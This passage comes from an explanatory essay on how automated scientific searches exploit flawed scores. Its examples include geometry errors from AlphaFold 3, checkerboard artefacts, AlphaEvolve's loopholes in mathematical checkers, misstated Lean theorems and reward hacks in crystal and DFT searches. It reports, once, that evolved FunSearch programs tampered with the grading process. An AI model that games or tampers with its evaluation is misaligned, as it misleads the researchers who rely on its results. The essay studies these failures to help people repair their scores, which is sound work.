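Many of these drugs do not act on HIV protease, so their predicted positions mean little, but a drug should keep its bonds and handedness wherever a program puts it. Inferring hydrogens from shape may count some slightly distorted molecules as wrong, though it cannot explain the errors in handedness. In a simpler example, AlphaFold 3 flattened cyclohexane, a puckered ring of six carbon atoms with 12 hydrogens, into the shape of benzene, which has only six hydrogens. When Goddard and Croll modified OpenFold 3 to include the hydrogens, the hydrogens were correct but the ring was still flat, probably because the program had never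 learned how hydrogens affect a molecule's shape.

The usual measure of success hid such errors for some time. Researchers judge a predicted position mostly by its root-mean-square distance from the experimental one, and count anything within 2 Å as correct. Suppose a program places 24 of a molecule's 25 atoms perfectly and puts the last one on top of its neighbour, 1.4 Å from where it belongs. The root-mean-square distance is 1.4/√25 = 0.28 Å, far below the 2 Å threshold. In 2023 Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane released PoseBusters, a program that checks bond lengths, angles, ring flatness, handedness and overlaps between atoms. They found that the deep-learning methods of the time often produced impossible geometry, and that none outperformed conventional docking programs once physical validity counted as well.

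Checks like these can change a ranking considerably. Goddard and Croll cite a 2026 white paper from the drug company Isomorphic Labs in which AlphaFold 3's success rate fell from 42% to 13% after predictions with bad bonds, overlaps or wrong handedness were removed. The company was promoting its own newer program, and the result depends on how strict the limits are. By default, PoseBusters allows bond lengths up to 25% outside the expected range. The bonds in benzene are only about 10% shorter than those in cyclohexane, so such a loose check of bond lengths could not distinguish the two.

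Steering, the last row of the table, applies corrective forces to the atoms while Boltz-2 generates their positions. It removed most of the errors in handedness. Goddard and Croll suspect that it acts too late to improve binding predictions, because by then the program has positioned the molecule without accounting for its chemistry. Jacobs (2025), in *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, reports a similar conclusion from researchers at the University of Basel, who found that co-folding programs memorise patterns without capturing physical relationships and often fail on unfamiliar proteins. If so, a drug search could keep selecting the wrong molecules even if every output passed a geometry check.

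### Checkerboards that look strong

A search can produce a physically impossible result even when its evaluator includes all the relevant physics, because a computer solves the equations only approximately. The classic example comes from topology optimisation, which engineers use to design light, stiff parts. The program divides a sheet into small squares called elements and decides how much material to put in each one to make the structure as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material. Early programs often filled whole regions with alternating solid and empty squares, like a chessboard. Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, showed that the pattern came from this approximation. Some researchers had thought that these regions might represent an optimal fine structure, according to Sigmund and Petersson's 1998 survey *Numerical instabilities in topology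 optimization*.

Solid squares in a checkerboard touch only at their corners. A corner has no width, so it cannot carry a load, and a real sheet of this kind would have no stiffness. The finite element method, the standard way to calculate how structures deform, computes movement only at the corners of the elements and fills in the rest with a simple formula. Suppose that the whole sheet stretches evenly. Each solid square then pulls on its corners. Every interior corner belongs to two solid squares on opposite sides of it, whose pulls are equal and opposite and cancel exactly. All the forces balance, so the program accepts the even stretch as a correct solution. Half of the squares are storing energy as if they were part of a continuous sheet, and the computed stiffness is

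½ × E + ½ × 0 = E/2

where E is the stiffness of a fully solid sheet. No real material could match this. The theoretical maximum for a half-solid sheet that is equally stiff in every direction is E/4.

The rest of the score increased the checkerboard's advantage. Programs usually let an element have any density ρ between 0 and 1, but engineers want parts that are clearly solid or clearly empty. To discourage intermediate densities, programs commonly make stiffness proportional to ρ³, so that these densities provide little stiffness for the material they use. An even sheet of half density then has a stiffness of only E/8. The checkerboard uses the same amount of material but consists entirely of solid and empty squares, so it appears four times as stiff.

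A filter removes the advantage. One common type replaces the density of each element with a weighted average over its surroundings. With a radius of 1.5 element widths, and weights equal to the radius minus the distance, an element counts for 1.5, each of its four side neighbours for 0.5 and each of its four diagonal neighbours for about 0.09. The weights add up to 3.84. Around a solid square, only the square itself and its diagonal neighbours are solid, so its filtered density is 1.84/3.84 = 0.48. An empty square has four solid side neighbours and ends up at 2/3.84 = 0.52. The checkerboard has become an almost even grey, and its computed stiffness is

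½ × (0.48³ + 0.52³) × E ≈ 0.126E

Alternating squares now give the program almost no advantage. Sigmund's original filter had a similar effect by smoothing the sensitivities, which indicate where extra material would help most. Both kinds of filter blur edges and prevent very thin parts, even where one would have been useful. Elements with more calculation points also represent the corners better, but they slow each step.

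### Finding the fault

Engineers can detect a checkerboard's false score by refining the mesh while keeping the design fixed. Heat flow is a clear example because the exact answer is known. If the solid squares conduct heat and the empty ones do not, the true conductivity of the pattern is zero. With one element per square, the finite element method calculates a conductivity half that of a solid sheet. Dividing every square into four elements lowers the ratio to 0.31, and further refinement brings it slowly towards zero. The design has to stay fixed because rerunning the search on a finer mesh could produce a finer checkerboard with the same false score.

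The best check on a trained model outside its training data is a more fundamental calculation or a model with different weaknesses, since a finer mesh cannot correct the model's errors there. Wicky and colleagues later ran their failed sequences through an updated version of RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor. Its confidence was low for most of them but high for almost all of the redesigned sequences, so the team could have used this comparison to detect the problem before any laboratory work. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement because models can fail in the same way, as they did on silver perchlorate.

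If the score omits a physical law, a second model may not catch the error, since all four programs in the Moscow study had trouble with the same two molecules. Someone has to know which law is missing and test it directly, for example by measuring bond lengths or by entering a molecule in both its charged and neutral forms. This kind of error is the hardest to find by routine checking, because a program can test only the laws someone has thought to include.

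DFT can also be wrong when used as the evaluator. Marcial and colleagues' searches found a structure of sodium cyanamide, Na₂CN₂, whose energy was 1.9 thousandths of an eV per atom below that of the known structure, according to the version of DFT underlying most of the potentials. Every other version they tried put its energy 16 to 56 thousandths above, so they treat the structure as a probable artefact. The same searches found a new structure of a magnesium compound, MgB₃C₃, that had a lower energy than the previously reported structures in every version they tried.

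## Why do searches return answers that are valid but trivial?

A search can also return a trivial candidate, which breaks no physical law and meets every condition the program checks but does not answer the question. Single-element crystals, which count towards mSUN, are one example. A search can return trivial candidates only if the conditions are weaker than the question. For instance, the code may test whether two lengths agree to nine decimal places when the researchers meant "equal".

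Mathematics shows the problem clearly because its questions usually have exact statements. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve has a language model write programs, some of which search for mathematical objects instead of constructing them directly. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It also found loopholes in several of the evaluators.

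### A polygon that is almost a line segment

One of the problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far from it. Mathematicians already knew of convex polygons in which every vertex has three others equally far from it.

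Terence Tao, who worked on the project, describes the first attempt in a 2025 blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the checker counted their distances as equal.

A polygon of this kind is easy to construct by hand. If the checker accepts distances that agree to within one part in a billion, eight points are enough, in two groups of four a distance of 1 apart. The points in each group are spaced 0.00001 apart along a shallow arc that bulges outwards. Each arc has a radius of 1 and is centred on the middle of the other arc. The eight points form a convex polygon. From any vertex, the four points at the far end are all about 1 away, and their distances differ by less than half a billionth, so every vertex passes even though the shape is practically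 a line segment.

Exact arithmetic would rule out this polygon. Four points on a circle determine its centre, so the same four points cannot lie on circles centred at two different vertices.

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by penalising short sides. They scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and found, for each vertex, the four distances that were closest together. The error was the largest ratio between one of these distances and their average, in whichever direction exceeded 1. They then calculated

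vertex score = error / (shortest side)²

In the eight-point polygon with spacing s, the largest error is about 2.25s², where zero is a perfect match. If the score divided this error only by s, the result would be about 2.25s, which a search could still push towards zero by squeezing the points together. Dividing by s² instead leaves about 2.25 at any small spacing, so squeezing the points doesn't improve the score. With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

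### Other loopholes in the scores

The search had failed in a similar way on the project's first problem. The score depended on integrals, which the evaluator estimated numerically, and AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and scored impossibly well. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose integrals a program can calculate exactly as sums.

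In another problem, the evaluator combined valid objects in a flawed way. AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large network, given its share of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, so this was a test. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The evaluator plotted the triangle share of each against its link share, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the true minimum.

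For example, a network of two equal groups, with every possible link between the groups and none inside them, has half of all possible links and no triangles. A network of three equal groups linked the same way has 2/3 of all possible links and 2/9 of all possible triangles. A straight line between these two points gives a triangle share of 0.133 at a link share of 0.6. The true minimum there is 0.142, because the curve bulges above the line. AlphaEvolve chose networks whose connecting lines cut off as much of the curve's bulges as possible.

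Between two points, the repaired score relied only on what can be proved: removing links never creates triangles, and adding links raises the triangle share by at most three times the increase in the link share. For the same two networks, this guarantees only that a triangle share of 0.222 is possible at a link share of 0.6. The search can lower that figure only by finding a better network, and with this score it converged on the correct curve.

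Some conditions are too weak because a program can test only finite cases. One problem was to find how small certain sets of sums and products can be as the underlying sets grow without limit. At the sizes tested, AlphaEvolve's construction slightly beat the expected growth rate. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the underlying sets being small and would be negligible in the limit.

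FunSearch had produced similar failures. Alex Novikov, a member of its team, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, as well as identical vectors. A cap-set checker could wrongly accept repeated vectors if it looked for three different points on a line but measured the size of the set by the length of the list. One point listed a thousand times would then count as a set of a thousand points with no three on a line. In some runs, evolved programs also tampered with the grading process.

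### Zero, constants and extra carbon

Some neural networks solve differential equations by training on the equation itself. The network represents a function u, and the score measures how badly u violates the equation at a set of sample points. For the shape of a vibrating string, the equation is

u″ + k²u = 0, with u = 0 at both ends

where k depends on the pitch. The function u = 0 satisfies this perfectly for every k, but it describes a string at rest. The shapes of real vibrations are sine curves, which fit only at particular values of k, so a search that also has to find k can reach the zero solution more easily. One remedy is to fix the size of the solution, for example by requiring the average of u² to be 1. This excludes zero, but it does not determine which of the infinitely many vibrations the network will find.

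Searches for conserved quantities have the same weakness. They look for a formula H, such as the energy of a pendulum, whose value stays the same as the system moves. If the score is the variance of H during the motion, the constant H = 7 gets a perfect score for every system. Banning constants does not help much, because multiplying any formula by 0.001 reduces its variance by a factor of a million. A better score divides the variance within each run by the variance between runs that start with different energies. Rescaling then has no effect, and a constant gives 0/0, which the program can reject. The square of the energy still passes, so someone has to recognise that it is the same discovery as the energy.

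In chemistry, automated searches have often improved their scores just by adding carbon. Early benchmarks for molecule generators rewarded a high logP, a logarithmic measure of how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. Each carbon added to a chain raises logP by about 0.5, so a program can keep improving its score by lengthening the chain, long after the molecule has stopped being a plausible drug.

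In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) tested a deliberately useless molecule generator. It inserted one carbon atom into a molecule from the training set and kept the result if it was chemically valid and not already in the set. The generator scored well on the standard measures, including validity, uniqueness, novelty and statistical resemblance to known molecules.

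Some later tests were stricter. Lee, Jo and Hwang (2023), in *Exploring Chemical Space with Score-based Out-of-distribution Generation*, counted a promising molecule as novel only if its similarity to every training molecule was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most molecules made by adding one carbon to a training molecule would fail this test. But one carbon can greatly change how well a drug works, so the rule can exclude a molecule that a chemist might want.

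### Proofs of the wrong statement

A search can return trivial answers even when a proof checker verifies them. Most AI mathematics now uses Lean, a programming language in which people or programs write theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a proof cannot pass because of approximate equality or lucky sampling. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the one that mathematicians care about.

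*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems, compiled by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Contributors have so far corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended problem. The paper sorts these errors by where they arise:

- In a translation error, the original wording is clear and correct, but the Lean version departs from it.
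- In an underspecified problem, the original is accurate but leaves something unsaid, such as the exclusion of an obvious case.
- In a source error, the original text itself does not say what its author meant.

At least 83% of the corrected statements had translation errors. The total number of corrected statements doesn't give the collection's error rate, because it includes only mistakes that someone has noticed.

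Erdős Problem 978 shows how much ordinary wording can leave out. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k and originally asked whether f(n) is "(k−2)-power-free" for infinitely many whole numbers n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides it. Consider

f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8

The polynomial f has degree 5, so the question is whether infinitely many of its values are cube-free. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, and so is every value of f. Since 8 is 2³, no value is cube-free, and the answer for this polynomial is trivially no. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a corrected version, which rules out this obstruction for every prime and adds two conditions on k.

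The best-documented case of an AI proof affected by such a gap is Erdős Problem 728. It asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if

a! b! divides n! k!

Without further conditions, one can set a = b = n. Then k = n, both sides equal n! n!, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. Requiring a and b to be smaller than n by some fixed proportion excludes such cases.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that on 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof he had obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system. The problem's wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague at the time, and the proof settled one reading of it. Forum participants agreed to treat this as a partial result and worked out which version Erdős had probably intended. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to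 that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof. It shows that for infinitely many n, with a and b both well below n, the gap can lie between any two chosen multiples of log n.

Lean accepted both proofs. People decided which one answered the question by discussing what Erdős meant, and his intention remains somewhat uncertain. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) lists the result as an affirmative answer to a strengthened version because the original statement is ambiguous.

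Such mismatches can be common when a program attempts many problems at once. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, attempted 700 Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) reports that experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 were correct only for a misreading of the problem, and many of these solutions were trivial.

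A misstated theorem does not always spoil the result. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove the collection's version of Erdős Problem 124, which contained an unintended extra assumption. Such an assumption can make a theorem easier to prove, but Aristotle's proof did not use this one.

Having independent people write the statement before anyone has a proof helps prevent trivial results. OpenAI proved in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean theorem used the existing statement from Formal Conjectures with only technical adjustments, so OpenAI had no opportunity to choose an easier one. The theorem settles the versions of the problem with an outside force, but not those without one.

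Checking the statement is also far less work than checking the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof released as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of it, but a mathematician who trusts the kernel needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on.

### What each repair leaves open

Exact arithmetic eliminates false equalities, but it can limit which solutions a search can find. In a problem about how often points can lie on lines, Georgiev and colleagues gave the points whole-number coordinates and the lines rational slopes so that the program could decide every case exactly. Some arrangements have no whole-number version, so the search could not find them.

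Interval arithmetic allows more freedom. It calculates lower and upper limits that are certain to contain the true value, so it can prove that one quantity is larger than another. It cannot by itself prove that two distances are equal, because even a very narrow interval for their difference will contain values other than zero. Sometimes a theorem supplies the missing proof. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The numerical solution had tiny overlaps, but they were small enough for a mathematical argument to turn it into an exact one.

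A strict check can also guide a search poorly, since it may give a near miss the same score as a hopeless candidate. One solution is to search with a fast approximate score and apply the strict check at the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) did this for a bound on how quickly the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. The search used rounded numbers. A separate program then converted the solution to fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, so that rounding could not make the bound look better than it was.

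Non-degeneracy conditions, such as the penalty on short sides, block only the trivial answers that someone has thought of. They can also reject genuine solutions. If a true counterexample to the polygon problem needs some very short sides, any numerical error will cause the repaired score to steer the search away from it. In a problem about long cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide, because the search could use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. This requirement would also reject an arrangement with a real contact outside the cube.

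Conservative scoring gives credit only for what the program can prove. The "moving sofa" problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. If the program checked the shape's position only at separate moments, the shape could cut through the wall between checks. The scoring therefore counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve's best sofa had a guaranteed volume of 1.81 and an estimated volume of 1.84. Even the guaranteed volume exceeded the 1.77 estimated for the better of two earlier designs. However, conservative scoring will miss a real improvement that is smaller than the safety margin.

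None of these methods can detect when a condition is precise and correctly checked but expresses the wrong question. That requires an expert, and the time it takes varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions.

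Programs can help experts decide which formal statements to check. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are simple tests and supporting facts, which can expose a faulty definition. Its maintainers also run automated provers that try to prove and disprove every statement in the collection. When they inspect the successes by hand, they mostly find misstated problems, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to reread the theorem. This method would miss a misstated problem that is as hard as the intended one.

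## Why does adding a constraint open a new loophole?

A constraint removes some candidates from a search, but the search still looks for the highest score among the rest, and the candidate with that score may be another exploit. Suppose the best genuine candidate scores 10, and the search can also reach exploits that score 30, 22, 15 and 8. If a constraint blocks the exploit that scores 30, the search returns the one that scores 22, and if a second constraint blocks that one, it returns the one that scores 15. After a third constraint, the search returns the genuine candidate. The exploit that scores 8 doesn't need to be blocked because the genuine candidate outscores it.

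In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) closed one loophole and then found another when they used a language model to design three-dimensional solar panels. Their early designs collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but some of the panels floated in mid-air, so that sunlight could pass underneath them. The team then required every panel to connect to the ground. The next high-scoring designs contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels so close together that the simulator missed the shadows between them and let several panels collect the same light. Once the team had blocked both exploits, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, and 2.9% more than a cube-shaped design from 2012 with the same panel area.

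Both loopholes were in the simulator from the start, and the first guard only exposed the second. A guard can also create a new loophole. The records of one crystal search are unusually complete and show both effects.

### Five rewards for one crystal generator

Prakash and colleagues went through five versions of their reward (the usual term for a score in reinforcement learning) before arriving at the one that raised mSUN to 45.5%. Training turned up a different exploit in each version.

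The earliest reward measured how far the atoms moved during relaxation, and less movement scored higher because a crystal at an energy minimum should stay put. But atoms can also stay put in a poor arrangement, either because it is a local minimum with much higher energy than the best one or because the relaxation program stops too early. With a loose stopping rule, the generator produced crystals that hardly moved but had implausible energies. With a strict rule, the rewards within a group of crystals differed by only 0.045 Å, which was only noise, and learning stopped. How far a crystal's atoms move does not indicate its energy, so the team switched to a reward based on energy.

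The team chose to reward low formation energy, the energy relative to the pure elements. Fluorine binds strongly to most metals, so many fluorine compounds have very low formation energies. Over 350 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing the metal ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. The median formation energy fell to −2.31 eV per atom, but the median crystal lay 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, the worst result of the runs compared. The crystals were strongly bonded, but the competing phases were bonded even more strongly, so the team switched to rewarding a low energy above the hull.

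This version put no limit on the reward, so a crystal scored higher the further it lay below the hull. That works only if the list of competing phases is complete. With AB missing from the database, the imaginary crystal A₃B appears to lie 0.20 eV per atom below the hull instead of 0.05 above it. The unlimited reward is 0.20 for A₃B and zero for a compound that sits exactly on a well-documented hull. Any error from a missing phase makes a crystal look too stable, because removing a phase can raise the hull but never lower it.

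The generator converged on a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that the machine-learned potential placed far below the hull. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to errors in the potential and to the small number of competing phases in that system. They responded by capping the reward at 0, which every crystal at or below the hull received. Any other crystal received a penalty equal to its height above the hull, up to 1. Under this reward, A₃B would tie with a truly stable compound instead of beating it.

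The cap removed the reward for extreme depth, but a high score was still easier to reach on a sparse hull. The fourth version combined the capped reward with a leftover geometry term. Over 750 rounds, the generator shifted to compounds of oxygen and fluorine, and the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59%. One was F₁₇O₃, which the potential placed 0.073 eV per atom above the hull. DFT gave a similar figure, 0.086, but could not settle whether the crystal was metastable, because the DFT hull was built from a list of phases with the same gaps, and only six known phases were available for comparison.

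The team tried penalising the generator for moving away from its original choice of elements, but the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%. They then withheld the reward from any crystal with fewer than 12 known phases on or very near the hull for its set of elements. With this rule, the fluorine share fell to 7%, and the median number of reference phases stayed near 32 instead of falling to 3 as it had before.

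Withholding the reward created the fifth exploit. A set containing only one element always has few reference phases, so every pure element was exempt from scoring. In a run with this rule, the exempt share of the output rose from 19% to 58%, almost entirely because of single elements in new packings. The number of single elements that counted towards mSUN rose from 6 to 242 per 1,000 crystals during training. For a second generator, which had learned from a database about 20 times larger, it rose from 0 to 104 per 1,000 with an earlier version of the same reward.

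### Why no score can be better than a low one

The single elements earned nothing during training, so their spread needs an explanation. The training method compares crystals within a group and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar crystals more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. An exempt crystal does not count towards the average and has an advantage of 0, the same as an average compound. It therefore has a higher advantage than every below-average compound.

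Consider a group of ten crystals. Six are poor compounds with a reward of −1, two are good compounds with a reward of 0, and two are exempt. The average over the eight scored crystals is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each poor compound has an advantage of −0.58 and each good one +1.73. Suppose the generator has one adjustable weight for each kind of crystal and chooses between the kinds in proportion to their weights. A simple training step multiplies each weight by e raised to the power of that kind's total advantage divided by ten:

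poor: 0.6 × e^(−0.35) ≈ 0.42

good: 0.2 × e^(0.35) ≈ 0.28

exempt: 0.2 × e^0 = 0.20

The weights now add up to about 0.91, so the shares are 47% poor, 31% good and 22% exempt. The exempt share grew from 20% to 22% although its weight did not change, because the poor compounds lost more weight than the good ones gained.

In this simplified model, the exempt share starts to shrink once good compounds outnumber poor ones. The real generator chooses an element for every atom, so it has far more ways to make a poor compound than a good one. This may be why its exempt share rose so much.

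One fix is to give every crystal on a sparse hull a penalty of −1 instead of no reward. This eliminates the single elements, but it also discourages real compounds in little-studied systems. The team's final version penalised only single elements and left other crystals on sparse hulls unscored. Each run in the table was evaluated on 2,500 generated crystals. The last column is calculated from the published share of each run's mSUN crystals that lie on sparse hulls.

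| Treatment of sparse hulls during training | mSUN crystals | Compounds among them | On hulls with at least 12 reference phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 336 | 329 | about 263 |
| No reward on any sparse hull | 939 | 437 | about 344 |
| Penalty on every sparse hull | 841 | 840 | about 811 |
| Penalty for single elements, no reward on other sparse hulls | 1,138 | 1,134 | about 871 |

The run with the exploit has a better mSUN than the run that penalised every sparse hull, although it produced only about half as many compounds. The final version produced 294 more compounds than the run with the blanket penalty, but about 234 of these lie on sparse hulls, where nobody can tell whether they are stable until someone calculates the missing phases. On well-documented hulls the advantage is only about 60. A pair of runs from before the team added its reward for novelty and uniqueness shows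 a similar gap, so the advantage is probably real, but much smaller than the headline figures.

### Putting a price on breaking a rule

Many constraints lower the score of a candidate that breaks a rule instead of rejecting it. A search will still break the rule whenever doing so raises the score by more than the penalty. Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, used such a penalty in a search for a better version of density functional theory (DFT).

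DFT works from the density of electrons. One part of the calculation, the exchange–correlation functional, covers quantum effects for which nobody has a practical exact formula, and researchers have proposed more than 200 approximations. Duston and colleagues started from ωB97M-V, one of the most accurate. In each iteration, a language model proposed a change to the formula, and a program fitted its adjustable numbers to a training set of known reaction energies. The program then scored the formula by its error on a separate validation set. The team kept a third set, the test set, for the final evaluation.

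When the search did not penalise violations of three physical rules and one numerical rule, every top-scoring functional broke at least three of the four, and most broke all of them. The best, SAFS26-x, exceeded every tolerance by a wide margin.

| Rule | What it requires | Deviation of SAFS26-x |
|---|---|---|
| Spin symmetry | Swapping the labels "up" and "down" for electron spin leaves the energy unchanged | 350 times the tolerance |
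| Uniform electron gas | The exchange part has the correct value when electrons are spread evenly | 3.3 times the tolerance |
| Coordinate scaling | Stretching or shrinking a molecule leaves a certain factor in the exchange energy unchanged | 122 times the tolerance |
| Grid convergence | The energy hardly depends on the points in space at which the program samples the density | 6.7 times the tolerance |

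The formula broke spin symmetry because it included a term equal to −0.174 times the difference between the up and down densities, divided by their sum. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this term. The term lowered the training error for molecules such as oxygen, which have more electrons of one spin than the other. It can help only if the spins are labeled consistently in the data. Chemistry programs usually label the more numerous spin "up", so the search had probably fitted that convention.

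The grid violation came partly from estimating the density's curvature by comparing neighbouring sample points. Changing the spacing of the points changed the estimate, and therefore the energy. The formula also contained a very steep switch, which magnified small differences in density between grids. The uniform-gas error came from a small neural network inside the formula, whose output was nonzero even when all its inputs were zero.

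In their main searches, Duston and colleagues multiplied the score by 0.9 for each broken rule:

score = (3.45 / validation error) × 0.9ⁿ

Here n is the number of broken rules, and errors are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Since 1/0.9 is about 1.11, breaking one rule improves the final score if it raises the raw score by more than 11%. The threshold is 23% for breaking two rules and 52% for breaking all four. The raw score is inversely proportional to the error, so raising it by 11% requires a 10% lower error.

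The penalty was large enough in this case. ωB97M-V had a validation error of 4.02, so a functional that broke one rule needed an error below 3.62 to beat it. No functional the team reported had an error that low. The penalty even led the search to accept a less accurate formula. At iteration 8, a new term reduced the validation error from 4.40 to 4.34 but broke the uniform-gas rule, and the resulting functional scored about 0.715. At iteration 80, a descendant without that term in the exchange part had a larger error, 4.54, but a higher score, 0.760.

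The same 10% penalty would be too small for a task with more room for improvement, such as one where breaking a rule could halve the error. The penalty also depends only on whether a functional breaks a rule, not on how badly. A functional that exceeds a tolerance 350 times over gets the same penalty as one that barely exceeds it, and deviations below the tolerance get no penalty. SAFS26-b, the best functional from a search that enforced all four rules, contains a term that slightly violates the uniform-gas rule but stays within its 0.5% tolerance.

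Another search enforced only the three physical rules. Its best functional, SAFS26-a, satisfied all three but failed the grid check. Its error on the combined validation and test sets was 3.70, compared with 3.83 for SAFS26-b and 3.81 for SAFS26-x. The unrestricted search produced a functional that broke every rule and was still less accurate than SAFS26-a. The constraints probably helped by steering the search away from formulas that fit the training data well but don't carry over to new reactions.

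### An exploit that no physical rule covers

None of these rules prevented overfitting to the validation set. The program fitted each formula to the training set, but the search kept or discarded formulas according to their validation errors. After hundreds of such choices, the surviving formulas partly fitted chance patterns in the validation set, another example of the optimizer's curse.

The clearest case came from a run in which Duston and colleagues removed two features that kept the proposals varied. The run had one population instead of the normal four separate ones, and it mostly built on the current best formula, whereas the search usually chose one at random. The language model began to copy a high-scoring formula, freeze its numbers and add a small correction. In the most extreme case, it froze 61 numbers and left only 4 to be fitted. The result had a validation error of 3.64,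 the lowest of any run, but a test error of 4.09. SAFS26-a had almost the same validation error, 3.65, and a test error of 3.41. The new functional also did worse on the test set than ωB97M-V, the functional the search started from, which had an error of 3.64.

A milder form of the problem appeared in the ordinary searches. When the team ran the search with all four rules for 800 iterations instead of 400, the validation error fell slightly further, but the test error rose substantially.

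Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026), in *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, used the same four checks and penalty, and added a stricter requirement that a functional pass every check before they ran full calculations with it. Their functional O159 had a validation error of 3.33 and a test error of 3.82. A later one, O396, had a lower validation error of 3.14, but its test error was 3.84. Both passed every check. The language-model agents had looked at validation errors while designing O396, so its lower validation error is weak evidence of improvement.

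A formula can also pass a check without obeying the rule behind it, as Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani point out. For example, they tested the uniform-gas rule at four densities, so a formula could pass and still break the rule at another density.

Constraints can also exclude good candidates. GAS22, a functional from an automated search in 2022, fails the uniform-gas check, but its test error of 3.60 was lower than those of O159 and O396. On a separate benchmark, however, O159 did better on average than GAS22. The choice of test set can therefore affect whether enforcing the constraint appears worthwhile.

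*Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (Adhikari, 2026) describes a search that relied much less on a benchmark. A language model revised an existing functional, r2SCAN, to improve its predictions of band gaps, which determine whether a solid conducts electricity. A program verified that each proposal met the physical constraints. The fitting used no molecules or solids with chemical bonds, so the search had much less opportunity to adapt its formula to accidents in such data. The average band-gap error over 24 solids fell from 1.26 to 0.96 eV, and the average error over 329 reactions also fell. This approach is possible because theorists know many exact constraints on functionals, but nobody has a comparable list for useful crystals.

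### Do the guards eventually suffice?

One could argue that these sequences are ordinary debugging, in which a team finds an exploit, blocks it, and after a few rounds has a score that works. The solar-panel search produced usable designs after its repairs, and the crystal generator's last guard worked well. In three runs that differed only in their random starting numbers, between 2 and 15 crystals per 1,000 were single elements that counted towards mSUN, compared with about 250 without the guard.

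Prakash and colleagues also checked whether the exploit had moved elsewhere. They decided in advance to treat more than 15 crystals in any one family of compounds on sparse hulls as a warning sign. The largest family, compounds of bromine and caesium, reached 11.

This is good evidence that the guard reliably blocks single elements, but weaker evidence that no exploit remains, because the three runs used the same generator and an earlier version of the reward, and the alarm covered only sparse hulls. Other figures from the final generator suggest that it may now exploit a different weakness. Training raised the average formation energy of its crystals from −0.73 to −0.06 eV per atom, barely below that of the pure elements. The team used DFT to check 22 of the final generator's crystals on well-documented hulls, and six consisted entirely of rare-earth metals, such as Nd₈TmY and LuSmY₃.

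Rare-earth metals are so chemically similar that mixing them usually changes the energy very little, so almost any arrangement of them will lie within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Most exact arrangements are also not in a database. Six out of 22 is not a reliable rate, because the team chose the sample to cover different numbers of elements and included some special cases. The calculated energies are probably right, but a chemist looking for new compounds might see many of these crystals as ordinary alloys.

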